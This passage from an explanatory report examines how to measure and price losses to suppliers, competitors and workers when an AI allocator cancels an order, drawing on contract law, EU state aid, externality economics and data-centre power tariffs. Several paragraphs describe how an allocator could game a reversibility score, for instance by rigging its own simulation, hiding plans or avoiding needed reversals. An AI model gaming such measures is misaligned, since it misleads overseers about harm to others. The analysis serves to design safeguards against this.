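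In the original example, the manufacturer can cancel for free, and the supplier accepted that risk when it signed. The manufacturer therefore breaks no promise by cancelling and owes the supplier nothing on any of these grounds.

### Paying for the right to cancel

Many US government contracts let the government end them whenever that suits it, a right called termination for convenience. The Congressional Research Service's *Terminating Contracts for the Government’s Convenience* explains that using this right does not breach the contract, and that the contractor's settlement is partly payment for the right.

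Under *Subpart 49.2* of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's purchasing rulebook, when the government terminates a fixed-price contract, it pays the contractor a profit on preparations and finished work, but not the profit the contractor expected from the rest of the contract. It also does not pay consequential damages, which are losses that follow indirectly from the termination.

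If a US agency had placed the component order on these terms, the supplier could have claimed its $3.2 million in costs. If the agency accepted all of them and added profit at the order's rate of about 5%, the settlement would be nearly $3.4 million. The $400,000 the supplier lost by refusing the other buyer would probably count as consequential damages, which the supplier would have to bear.

The payment can also reach firms further down the supply chain. Under *Part 49* of the overhauled regulation, a subcontractor has no direct contract rights against the government, but the main contractor has to settle with its subcontractors, and they have to settle with theirs. The competitor that closed its production line would get nothing because it has no contract in this chain.

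### When the recipient has already spent the money

A clawback raises a different problem, because the allocator wants something back from a person who may have acted on it. English law deals with this through the change-of-position defence, which the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, recognised in *Lipkin Gorman v Karpnale* (1991). A partner in a law firm had stolen the firm's money and gambled it away at the Playboy Club in London, which did not know the money was stolen. The judges made the club return £154,695, its net gain from the stolen money, but not the larger sum the thief had staked, because the club had paid him winnings.

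Lord Templeman, one of the judges, illustrated the principle with a thief who gives a friend £20,000. If the friend innocently buys a car that he would not otherwise have bought, he owes the victim only the car's second-hand value. If he innocently spends the money on a trip round the world that he would not otherwise have taken, he owes nothing. Lord Goff added that spending the money is not enough, since the recipient might have had the same expenses anyway. Anyone who spends the money in bad faith also cannot use the defence. Lord Goff allowed the defence because he thought that forcing an innocent person to repay can be a greater injustice than leaving the original owner without the money.

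Suppose an AI system that manages grants pays a museum $100,000 by mistake. The museum spends $60,000 on an exhibition it would not otherwise have held and $40,000 on heating bills it would have had to pay anyway. An English court would probably let the funder recover only the $40,000. The other $60,000 would then appear as a loss on the funder's own ledger, so the defence makes a ledger-only measure more accurate for clawbacks. The defence does little to help the component supplier, because the manufacturer wants back only a deposit that the supplier had agreed to return.

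### Restoring a market

The European Union is much stricter with companies that receive unlawful state aid. A government that wants to give a company a financial advantage must normally notify the European Commission and wait for approval. If the government gives the aid without approval and the Commission finds it incompatible with the single market, the company must repay it with interest.

According to the European Commission's *Commission Notice on the recovery of unlawful and incompatible State aid* (2019), the purpose of recovery is to restore the market to its situation before the aid, not to get the government the best return. A company can rarely avoid repayment by arguing that it trusted the government, because a careful business should check whether the Commission has approved the aid. The EU's Court of Justice has accepted only once, in 1987, that a recipient had a legitimate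 expectation of keeping its aid. A company would have to repay unlawful aid even if it had spent the money on something of no lasting value.

Repayment removes the advantage from the company that received the aid, but it does not directly help a competitor that has already left the market. Suppose a government gives a ferry company €10 million, a rival closes two years later, and the ferry company then repays everything with interest. The government gets the money, while the rival has sold its ships and lost its crews and might face the same sunk costs as any newcomer if it tried to return.

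The market could end up with fewer companies than if the government had left the aid in place. In the Commission's view, a company that cannot repay is in principle surviving only because of the aid, so it has to leave the market. Two ferry companies would then have closed instead of one. Someone else might buy the ships, since the notice requires an open sale at market prices, but the notice includes no measures to bring the first rival back.

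The rival can seek compensation separately. According to a Commission notice in the Official Journal of the European Union (2021), competitors can sue the government in national courts for losses that unlawful aid caused them. A company that the aid forced out of business may be able to claim more than its lost profits. But national courts have rarely awarded damages, because competitors find it hard to prove that the aid caused their losses and to calculate them.

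One French case shows what such proof involves. Corsica Ferries sued over aid to its main competitor, and an appeal court appointed an expert, who estimated how many customers had switched to the competitor because of the aid and how much income Corsica Ferries had lost as a result. Estimating the counterfactual baseline for this one firm required a court, an expert and a market with few companies.

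The EU's most useful protection for competitors may be the rule that governments must wait for the Commission's approval before paying aid, which can stop the aid before anyone has reacted to it. If a government pays too early and the Commission later approves the aid, the recipient still owes interest for the period before approval, and competitors may still be able to claim for the harm the early payment caused.

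### Losses that arrive through prices

Economists ask whether a loss to one person is also a loss to everyone taken together. A factory that pollutes a river harms a fishery directly, while one that buys a lot of steel harms other steel users only by raising the price, an effect called a pecuniary externality. *Externalities in Economies with Imperfect Information and Incomplete Markets* (Greenwald and Stiglitz, 1986) describes the traditional view that pecuniary externalities do not make a competitive economy less efficient.

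If a price changes by a small amount dp, sellers gain y × dp and buyers lose x × dp, where y is the quantity sold and x the quantity bought. The combined effect is

(y − x) × dp,

which is zero because sales equal purchases. For example, if a large order raises the price of a component from $100 to $102 and the market sells a million of them, buyers pay $2 million more and sellers receive $2 million more. People will also change how much they buy and produce. But they were already making their best choices at prices that reflected true costs, so a small adjustment makes almost no difference to their total welfare.

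By this reasoning, some of the supplier's losses matter more than others. Steel, labour and factory time went into a $4 million machine that is now worth $1 million, and nobody else gained the missing $3 million. The supplier also lost a $400,000 profit by refusing another order, but another firm presumably filled that order and earned something similar. If a court repaid the supplier's full reliance loss, the award would therefore include $400,000 that is mostly not a loss to the economy.

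The competitor's closed line is harder to classify. If the order raised the price of the component until the line was unprofitable, and markets were complete and competitive, closing the line would not be a waste, because the component would have gone to a buyer who valued it more. The competitor's owner would still be up to $2 million poorer, but the manufacturer and the component's sellers would have gained at least as much, judging by what everyone knew at the time.

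Greenwald and Stiglitz show that this reassuring result depends on complete markets and good information, which no real economy has. They measure the net benefit of introducing a small tax as

Π − B,

where Π is its effect on firms' profits through anything other than prices, and B is the extra money that households would need, for similar reasons, to stay as well off as before. In the traditional case, both are zero and no small tax can help. If buyers cannot check the quality of what they buy, for instance, a tax can change the average quality on sale. Then the two terms cancel only by coincidence, and some tax or subsidy could almost always make everyone better off. Lee and Zeckhauser (1982), in *Pecuniary Externalities Do Matter when Contingent Claims Markets are Incomplete*, had already made the case for one kind of missing market, in contracts that pay out if a particular event happens.

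The competitor could have used such a contract. Suppose keeping the line idle until day 80 would cost $300,000, and the line would be worth $2 million again if the manufacturer cancelled. With a 20% chance of cancellation, keeping the line is worth $400,000 on average, so a well-informed competitor with enough money would keep it. But the competitor may not know that the order can be cancelled, or its bank may refuse to lend it $300,000 on a 20% chance. Nobody sells insurance against a rival's purchasing plans. If the competitor closes the line and the manufacturer then cancels, the competitor will have lost a $2 million line that it could have kept for $300,000.

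The competitor may also have found the component sold out rather than too expensive. Greenwald and Stiglitz include rationing by queue among the situations where government intervention can help, because a queue gives the parts to whoever ordered first, not necessarily to whoever values them most. Buyers of gas turbines and factory slots often face such queues.

This doesn't show that the manufacturer should pay the competitor $2 million. Greenwald and Stiglitz prove that a helpful tax exists, but they don't prove that it should equal full compensation, and they leave out the politics of introducing it. Their calculations also concern small changes, and closing a production line is a large one. Some of the $2 million would still be a transfer, since other producers would pick up the competitor's customers.

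### What a measure should count

A measure limited to reliance would record $3.6 million for the component order, all of it the supplier's, and would miss the competitor's line. The measure is appealing because the manufacturer asked the supplier to prepare and could ask to see its invoices. It also leaves companies free to compete, since a rival that loses business has not relied on any promise from them. But an allocator could reserve all of a scarce part from a supplier with idle machines, wait for a competitor to close and then cancel. The measure would record only the supplier's spending, which would be almost nothing.

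Counting every lasting loss would bring the total to $5.6 million, plus whatever the 50 workers lost. This comes closest to what most people probably mean by "reversible", and any loss an allocator shifted onto someone else would still appear in the score. But as the bakery example shows, lasting losses are so common in ordinary trade that hardly any purchase would count as reversible, and people would again have to approve everything. Counting only losses above a minimum size would help, but a large company can cause a large loss simply by choosing a better supplier. Subtracting other people's gains would shrink many of the totals, but it would also let one firm's new sales cancel out another firm's bankruptcy.

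A narrower option is to count only losses to people who could not protect themselves. This fits the economic argument, because missing insurance and poor information can turn a price change into real waste. US purchasing rules contain a modest version of the idea. Under *Part 49*, an agency that needs to cut orders for an item it buys from both large and small businesses is to keep the small businesses' contracts going unless they clearly could not deliver in time. A termination notice must also include steps for helping employees if the job losses will be significant.

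Under this rule, the workers and the competitor would count, but the supplier might not, because it could have asked for a cancellation fee or waited 90 days before buying the machine. The measure would then leave out the $3 million, even though it is the clearest waste in the example. Someone would also have to judge who could have protected themselves, and that judgment can be wrong. The Bangladeshi factories that clothing brands refused to pay in 2020 had orders, which might have looked like protection until the brands cancelled them.

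The choice is easier if we separate measuring a loss from compensating it. A measure used only to decide whether a person reviews an order can include losses that no court would compensate, because a false alarm takes some of that person's time and perhaps causes a short delay. It could reasonably include any large loss that is not simply a transfer to someone else, whoever suffers it. On that basis, the machine and the closed line would both be reasons to send the component order to a person for approval.

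The rule for payment should be narrower, partly because compensation changes behaviour. With a 20% chance of cancellation, buying the machine at once costs the supplier $600,000 on average. If waiting until day 90 would cost only $100,000 in overtime and late deliveries, the supplier should wait. But it has no reason to wait if it expects the manufacturer to repay everything.

### When putting people back would wrong them

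By the time an allocation is reversed, some people will have made new arrangements that they prefer. One of the 50 workers may have found a better job, and the buyer that the supplier turned away may be happy with its new supplier. Returning the worker and the buyer to their old positions would undo some of the allocation's effects, but it would harm them both, as well as the new employer and the new supplier, who had no part in the original order.

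Fuller and Perdue's definition of reliance avoids this because it aims to put a person in "as good a position" as before, rather than the same one. Money can often do that. A worker who lost $5,000 in wages between jobs can accept $5,000 and stay in the new job.

When money is not enough, the allocator can offer to restore the old arrangement and let the other party decide. The US government needs a contractor's written agreement to reinstate a terminated contract, and NEH asked grantees whether they still wanted to do their projects before it reinstated their grants. Without that choice, a supplier that had taken on other work might have to abandon it when its old customer reversed the cancellation.

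The state-aid rules give the recipient no such choice, and recovery can hurt people who did nothing wrong. If the ferry company closes because it can't repay, its crews lose jobs that they may have taken without knowing about the aid. Wolters Kluwer's *New EU State aid Recovery Notice strengthens Commission’s hand* points out that other aims, such as preserving jobs, may compete with recovery, and predicts that the European courts will have to decide which comes first. One reason to be strict is that if hiring enough people protected a company from repayment, companies would have an incentive to spend unlawful aid quickly and on as many jobs as possible.

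The other party's consent does not protect everyone either. If the manufacturer changes its mind on day 100 and the supplier willingly takes the order back, the supplier may have to displace a customer who booked the machine in the meantime.

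## Can the effects on others be measured or priced in advance?

Someone deciding whether to approve the $10 million component order needs an estimate of how much a later cancellation would affect others. They need it on day 0, when the supplier has not yet bought its machine and the competitor's line is still running. The estimate could come from the results of earlier cancellations or from a simulation of how others will react. An allocator could also do without a precise estimate by limiting the size of its orders, paying for what it reserves or committing in stages. Electricity regulators have recently begun to use such payments on a large scale, because developers request far more power for AI data centres than they are likely to use.

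### Trial reversals

A company could measure how its cancelled orders affect suppliers by cancelling some orders on purpose. It would pick half of its possible suppliers at random, place an order with each, cancel after 80 days, and compare them with the half that got no order. The average difference between the two groups is the average residual effect.

If there is only one order to study, economists can build a comparison called a synthetic control from several firms that the order did not affect. The estimated residual effect on day t is

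Yₜ − Σ wⱼYⱼₜ,

where Yₜ is the value of the supplier's business and Yⱼₜ is the value of comparison firm j. The weights wⱼ add up to 1, and the economist chooses them so that the weighted average of the other firms tracked the supplier closely before the order.

Suppose that before the order the supplier was worth $20 million, firm B $16 million and firm C $24 million, and that B and C each get a weight of 0.5. On day 80, the supplier and B are each worth $17.2 million, and C is worth $24.8 million. The average of B and C is $21 million, so the supplier's estimated loss is $3.8 million. But B may have served the buyer the supplier turned away. If B made $400,000 from that buyer because of the order, the estimate overstates the loss by $200,000.

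The company gets this estimate after the supplier has lost the money. It can use the estimate for later orders, but only if they resemble the earlier ones. Trials also easily miss rare losses. If one cancellation in 50 leaves a supplier with a useless machine and a $3 million loss, the average loss is $60,000 per cancellation, but a company that ran 20 trials would have about a 67% chance of seeing no such loss. The trials would also harm some suppliers, and the company should compensate them.

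Trial reversals require the accounts of suppliers and of firms that never dealt with the company, and many of these businesses will refuse to share them. An allocator that wants a good score could choose suppliers with idle machines for its trials. Suppliers will delay spending if they suspect a trial, so the measured losses will be too low. The method is probably most useful for checking whether fees or simulations have come close to the real losses.

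### Exposure limits

A limit on exposure can be set without forecasting how anyone will react. Suppose the supplier sells $20 million of goods a year, and the manufacturer may not order more than 10% of any supplier's annual sales. Its largest possible order is then $2 million, too small to justify a $4 million machine. However, a supplier with sales of $100 million could take the whole $10 million order and would lose just as much on the same machine if the order were cancelled. The limit stops one cancellation from ruining a supplier, but it doesn't prevent the waste, and it steers orders towards large firms.

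To protect the competitor, the limit would have to apply to suppliers' free capacity for the component. If suppliers could make another $12 million of the component this quarter and the competitor needs $3 million of it, a limit of 75% would hold the manufacturer to $9 million and leave the competitor enough. The manufacturer would need to know how much free capacity its suppliers have, and they may not want to tell a customer that they are short of work.

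Splitting an order gets around either limit. Five subsidiaries could each order $2 million from the smaller supplier. Each would stay within its 10%, but the supplier would still see $10 million of demand and buy the machine.

Electricity tariffs contain rules against this. The *Data Center Tariff* of AEP Ohio, an electricity utility, applies to new data centres of 25 megawatts (MW) or more. It counts new facilities at one location together, so it covers three 24 MW buildings on the same site. It also combines the loads of companies with common ownership when it calculates their minimum charges. Pennsylvania's regulator went further in a model tariff for its utilities. According to K&L Gates' *Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission Adopts Model Interconnection Tariff For Large Load Customers* (2026), the model covers single customers of 50 MW and groups of nearby customers that together reach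 100 MW.

Grouping buyers by common ownership does not help when unrelated companies use AI purchasing agents that run on similar software. These agents could all order from the same supplier in the same week without anyone trying to evade a limit. Only the supplier sees the total, so it is best placed to apply the limit, but it has little reason to turn away sales.

### Deposits and fees

A deposit, fee or bond makes other people's expected losses a cost to the allocator. Private contracts do this for some suppliers, but not for those with little bargaining power or for people with no contract. A regulator can require every allocator to pay.

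A utility that builds power lines for a data centre that never opens is in much the same position as the component supplier, but it may be able to pass the cost on to its other customers. AEP Ohio stopped signing up new data centres in March 2023 while it studied an expected 30,000 MW of extra demand. In July 2025 Ohio's regulator, the Public Utilities Commission (PUCO), approved a special tariff and told the utility to end its moratorium. PUCO (2025) said the new rules would protect other customers from paying for underused investments. Microsoft, Amazon, Google and a manufacturers' group had backed a rival settlement.

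Developers first pay between $10,000 and $100,000 for a study and show that they control a site. Before construction, they sign a letter promising to repay all of AEP Ohio's building costs if they cancel the project or delay it by more than a year. The charge grows as the utility spends, so developers owe less if they cancel early.

Once service begins, a customer pays for most of its reserved power whether or not it uses that power. After a ramp-up of at most four years, a data centre that reserves 200 MW has to pay for at least 170 MW, or 85%, every month. The previous minimum was 65%, according to the law firm Vorys' summary, *Public Utilities Commission of Ohio Authorizes Tariff* (2025). The contract runs for eight years after the ramp-up, but a customer can leave after five of those years if it pays another three years of minimum charges.

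New Project Media's *AEP Ohio touts 'right-sized load' as data center pipeline shrinks further* (2026) reports that AEP Ohio gave PUCO figures in February 2026 showing more than 30,000 MW of initial interest. This fell to about 13,000 MW at 36 sites when developers had to request a study, and to 5,642 MW in signed contracts. Slides that its parent company showed to the regional grid operator, AEP's *2025 Load Forecast Adjustments* (2025), put the original queue at 38,000 MW.

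Most of the drop came before anyone had to sign a contract. The study fees for all 36 sites totaled at most $3.6 million, which is trivial for projects of this size. The fee probably removed requests from developers with no serious plans, while the need to control a site and the prospect of later charges may have discouraged others. The tariff's effect is uncertain because nobody has published a comparison with a similar utility that kept its old rules.

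In an appeal to the Ohio Supreme Court, the Ohio Manufacturers' Association called the starting figure of 30,000 MW speculative, according to The Marietta Times' *AEP Ohio says new data center tariff is working* (2026). If most of those projects were never going to happen, the tariff has mainly corrected a bad forecast. The correction is still useful because AEP Ohio now gives the smaller figure to the people who plan power lines.

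The party that receives a payment may also want it set too high. The Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *AEP Hits Record Earnings, Data Center Tariff Positions AEP for Even More* (2025) notes that minimum charges have raised AEP's revenue. The association's expert testified that the tariff could add billions of dollars to customers' costs. The association has its own interest in the dispute, but the general concern is sound. A component supplier could similarly overstate its cancellation costs, so whoever sets the fee needs invoices and resale prices to check its claim.

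Customers can also get around the rules. A developer could set up a company with no assets, so AEP Ohio demands collateral worth half of all the minimum charges unless the customer, or a sponsor that signs with it, has strong credit and plenty of cash. A developer could also reserve power to sell its place. The tariff lets a customer pass on up to a quarter of its capacity, but both parties must attest that no money changed hands beyond the listed costs. The largest gap is that existing customers are exempt for now. AEP Ohio had signed contracts for 12,219 MW before the tariff took effect, so about two-thirds of its contracted data-centre load is outside the new terms.

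In August 2026 PUCO dealt with a different kind of reversal, in which Ohio customers who chose another electricity supplier return to the utility's standard service. If a large data centre did this suddenly, the price could rise for everyone else on that service. *PUCO issues customer protection order* (VW Independent, 2026) reports that data centres must now give AEP Ohio 180 days' notice before returning. The utility will buy their power separately and charge them the whole cost.

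Texas chose a weaker charge for a much larger queue. Its regulator proposed a non-refundable interconnection fee in March 2026 and dropped it in September (DiGangi, 2026, *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection*). The fee would have been $50,000 per MW, but developers will instead pay a flat $100,000 for a first study (Novaknown, 2026, *Texas Makes It Cheaper for Data Centers to Tie up the Grid*). A 200 MW project would have paid $10 million under the proposed fee. With the flat fee, a developer can double its request at no extra cost.

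Other Texas rules do screen requests. Mondaq's *Recent Developments In Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) reports that most large projects had to put up $50,000 per MW in security by 24 July to enter the first group study. In September the state's grid operator, ERCOT, provisionally excluded 373 projects totalling 302.2 gigawatts (GW) from that study and included 362 totalling 194.3 GW, according to National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*. Projects also needed technical studies and other paperwork, so the security requirement explains only some of the exclusions.

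A 2025 Texas law also addresses duplicate orders by requiring each applicant to disclose whether it has made a similar request elsewhere in the state, according to POWER's *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue* (2026). That rule would not require a developer that asks for the same power in Texas and Ohio to disclose the Ohio request.

Even a well-chosen payment to the utility does not compensate everyone affected. *The U.S. Interconnection Queue System* (2026) describes how repeated studies and reassigned costs can spread from one project to others in the queue. Nor does paying in full increase the supply of turbines or transformers. *Capacity Markets for Large Loads under Supply-Chain Constraints* (2026) models rules that make data centres secure their own generating capacity, and finds that these rules can correct a price that is too low but can also crowd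 out new capacity in a neighbouring market that is short of it.

### Ordering in stages

If a buyer commits to one lot at a time, a supplier may be able to avoid spending on lots that the buyer later drops. Let N be the notice, meaning the time between the buyer's firm commitment to a lot and its delivery date. Let L be the time the supplier needs to prepare for the lot and make it. The supplier can wait for the commitment only if

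N ≥ L.

Suppose the manufacturer takes delivery of a $2.5 million lot every month and confirms each one 30 days ahead. The supplier needs 60 days to get the machine and 30 days to make the parts, so L is 90 days. It has to order the machine 60 days, or two monthly decisions, before the manufacturer commits to the lot that requires it. If the manufacturer gave 90 days' notice, the supplier could wait for that commitment before ordering, but the manufacturer could no longer drop a monthly lot at short notice.

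Some goods take longer to deliver than any practical stage can last. Large power transformers take three to five years to arrive, according to *Capacity Markets for Large Loads under Supply-Chain Constraints*, so a utility that waits for a data centre's final decision before ordering will connect it years late. The chip maker that Terwiesch and colleagues studied had the same problem on a smaller scale.

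Suppliers also act on the total they expect. In a 2011 laboratory experiment by Özer and colleagues, a manufacturer sent a supplier a non-binding forecast, and the supplier then chose its capacity. Suppliers tended to build more when the forecast was higher, although standard theory predicts that they will ignore it. Other teams replicated the result, as Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025) describe in *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*. Small changes in customers' demand can also grow into large swings in orders further up the supply chain, partly because firms read each order as a sign of future demand, according to research reviewed in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (2026).

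A buyer can exploit this by confirming $2.5 million in writing while telling the supplier to expect $10 million. Counting only firm lots would miss the difference, so the measure should also include forecasts the buyer has shared. Staging requires accurate figures for L, but a supplier that wants earlier commitments has a reason to exaggerate them.

### Simulating others' reactions

A conventional economic model gives each actor an explicit decision rule. For example, suppose the supplier would lose $100,000 by waiting out the cancellation period and would risk $3 million by buying the machine at once. It should wait if it thinks the chance of cancellation is above about 3.3%. A model that assumes the supplier expects a 5% chance will predict that it waits and loses nothing on the machine. If the supplier actually expects a 2% chance, it will buy the machine, so an error of three percentage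 points in its assumed expectation can make the predicted loss wrong by $3 million.

It is better to simulate a range of beliefs and report a probability. If the supplier buys early in 70% of the runs and the manufacturer has a 20% chance of cancelling, the expected loss on the machine is 0.7 × 0.2 × $3 million, or $420,000.

Language models can replace the explicit rules. A company could give one model the supplier's situation and another the competitor's, and compare what they do with and without the order. Zhang and colleagues tested such simulations on nine experiments about inventory, auctions, queues and supply chains. The models often reproduced the direction and statistical significance of the human results, but the spread of their answers frequently didn't match the spread of human answers. A simulation in which every supplier behaves like the average one could therefore miss the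 rare, large losses that may make up most of the total.

Realistic answers from a simulation are not evidence that it estimates the size of an effect correctly. In *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, Li and Ji (2026) compared three language models' answers with the results of an experiment in which 59,508 people in 62 countries saw different messages about climate change. The models' errors in predicting individual people's answers were only 7% larger than those of simple regressions. But in estimating how much each message changed people's answers, the models were off by about 9 percentage points and the regressions by about 4. The regressions had an advantage because they were fitted to real responses.

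Giving the models examples from similar people produced the most realistic answers but increased the errors about the messages' effects in eight of nine comparisons. A prompt based on a psychological theory reduced those errors in eight of nine. Li and Ji used small, older models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku), and Zhang and colleagues left out models designed to reason at length, so current systems may do better.

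Economic simulations show other gaps between agents and people. *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (2026) found that agents spent only 3–4% of an unexpected gain, while human households typically spend 20–50%. Jiang and colleagues found that their models reproduced the order swings seen in human supply chains but made steadier decisions than people do. *Artificial Institutions* (2026) found that changing only the trading rules, with supply and demand fixed, changed the agents' behaviour. Trading rules affect behaviour in real markets too, so a simulation of the component order would at least have to include the actual cancellation terms.

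*From Economic Agents to Agentic Economies* (2026) observes that researchers rarely validate such simulators against national economic data. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) discusses using them to rank options instead of measuring effects, because models tend to overestimate how strongly people respond. Even a reliable ranking may be too coarse for setting a fee. A simulation might show that a $10 million order is riskier for a supplier than a $1 million one, but not how much riskier.

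An allocator that runs its own simulation can try different prompts and models until the simulated supplier hardly reacts. A separate team could run it instead, record each prediction before the order, and compare it with what the real supplier did.

### Shared causes, moving baselines and new incentives

All of these methods have trouble when several causes act together. Pennsylvania's model tariff makes a customer pay for an upgrade that the network would not have needed without that customer. Suppose a power line has 100 MW to spare and two 80 MW data centres want to connect. If either withdrew, the other would fit, so each counts as the cause of the whole upgrade. If there are three, removing any one leaves 160 MW of demand, which still exceeds the spare capacity, so none of them counts as the cause. A utility can avoid this by taking customers in order of arrival, although the first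 then gets the spare capacity free. The competitor in the component market may have closed because of several buyers and a lost customer, with no clear order among them.

The baseline can also change while people argue about it. Data Center Frontier's *ERCOT Puts Texas AI Megawatts to the Test* reports that ERCOT counted 445.8 GW of requests in April 2026, of which 321 GW had no studies. By August the queue was 474 GW, and the groups in the September sorting add up to 496.5 GW. An official could report very different success rates for the same policy by choosing a different starting month. The policy also changes the baseline. If buyers cancel often, suppliers will keep spare machines and charge more, and those costs will look normal in a comparison with other suppliers in the same market.

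Counting effects on others creates new ways to improve a score without helping anyone:

- A buyer can hide its plans until the last moment. Suppliers that hear nothing spend nothing, so the recorded losses fall, but deliveries are late and competitors can't plan.
- It can stop others from adapting, for instance by forbidding the supplier to buy equipment before day 90 even if the supplier could have used the machine for other customers.
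- It can refuse to reverse a mistake. If the measure counts losses only after a cancellation, a purchasing system might pay $10 million for parts nobody needs to avoid recording a $3.6 million loss.
- It can do nothing. A system that never orders from a new supplier never harms one, and new suppliers never get a first order.

Counting the cost of late deliveries, unwanted purchases and missed orders would weaken these incentives. Recording the expected loss when the buyer places the order would also help, because keeping a bad order would then not improve the score. Inaction also harms others. Texas paused its approvals for large data centres in August while it audited the queue, and had not publicly announced an end to the pause by 28 November. The audit may prevent some wasted investment, but it also delays projects that are ready to connect.

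### Applying the designs to the component order

| Design | Supplier's $3.6 million | Competitor's $2 million line |
|---|---|---|
| Trial reversals | An estimate after day 80, useful for later orders | Hard to estimate, because similar firms need the same component |
| Exposure limit | Prevents the loss only if the supplier is small | Prevents the closure if the limit covers free capacity and counts split orders together |
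| Fee or deposit | Covers $3.2 million in spending, and the other $400,000 if the fee includes refused orders | Covers nothing |
| Stages | Prevent most of the loss if notice is longer than the supplier's lead time | Help only if the supplier leaves later lots open to other buyers |
| Simulation | A rough warning before the order | A rough warning before the order |

The best combination for the supplier is enough notice before each lot and a fee that rises with its documented spending. The fee would start near zero and reach $3.2 million once the supplier had bought the machine and trained its staff. Because that is above the purchasing system's $1 million cap on unrecoverable spending, a person would have to approve the order on day 0. With 90 days' notice before each lot, the supplier could wait to buy the machine until the manufacturer had committed to the lots that required it.

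The competitor has no contract and would receive none of that fee. A limit on free capacity would flag the $10 million order, since the largest order that leaves the competitor enough parts is $9 million. A simulation could then roughly estimate whether the competitor would close its line or find another component. The person reviewing the order could cut it by $1 million, or ask the supplier to tell other buyers that some of its capacity might come free, which might persuade the competitor to keep its line idle instead of closing it. However, the manufacturer may not want a rival to know so much about its plans, and competition law limits what rivals can tell each other.
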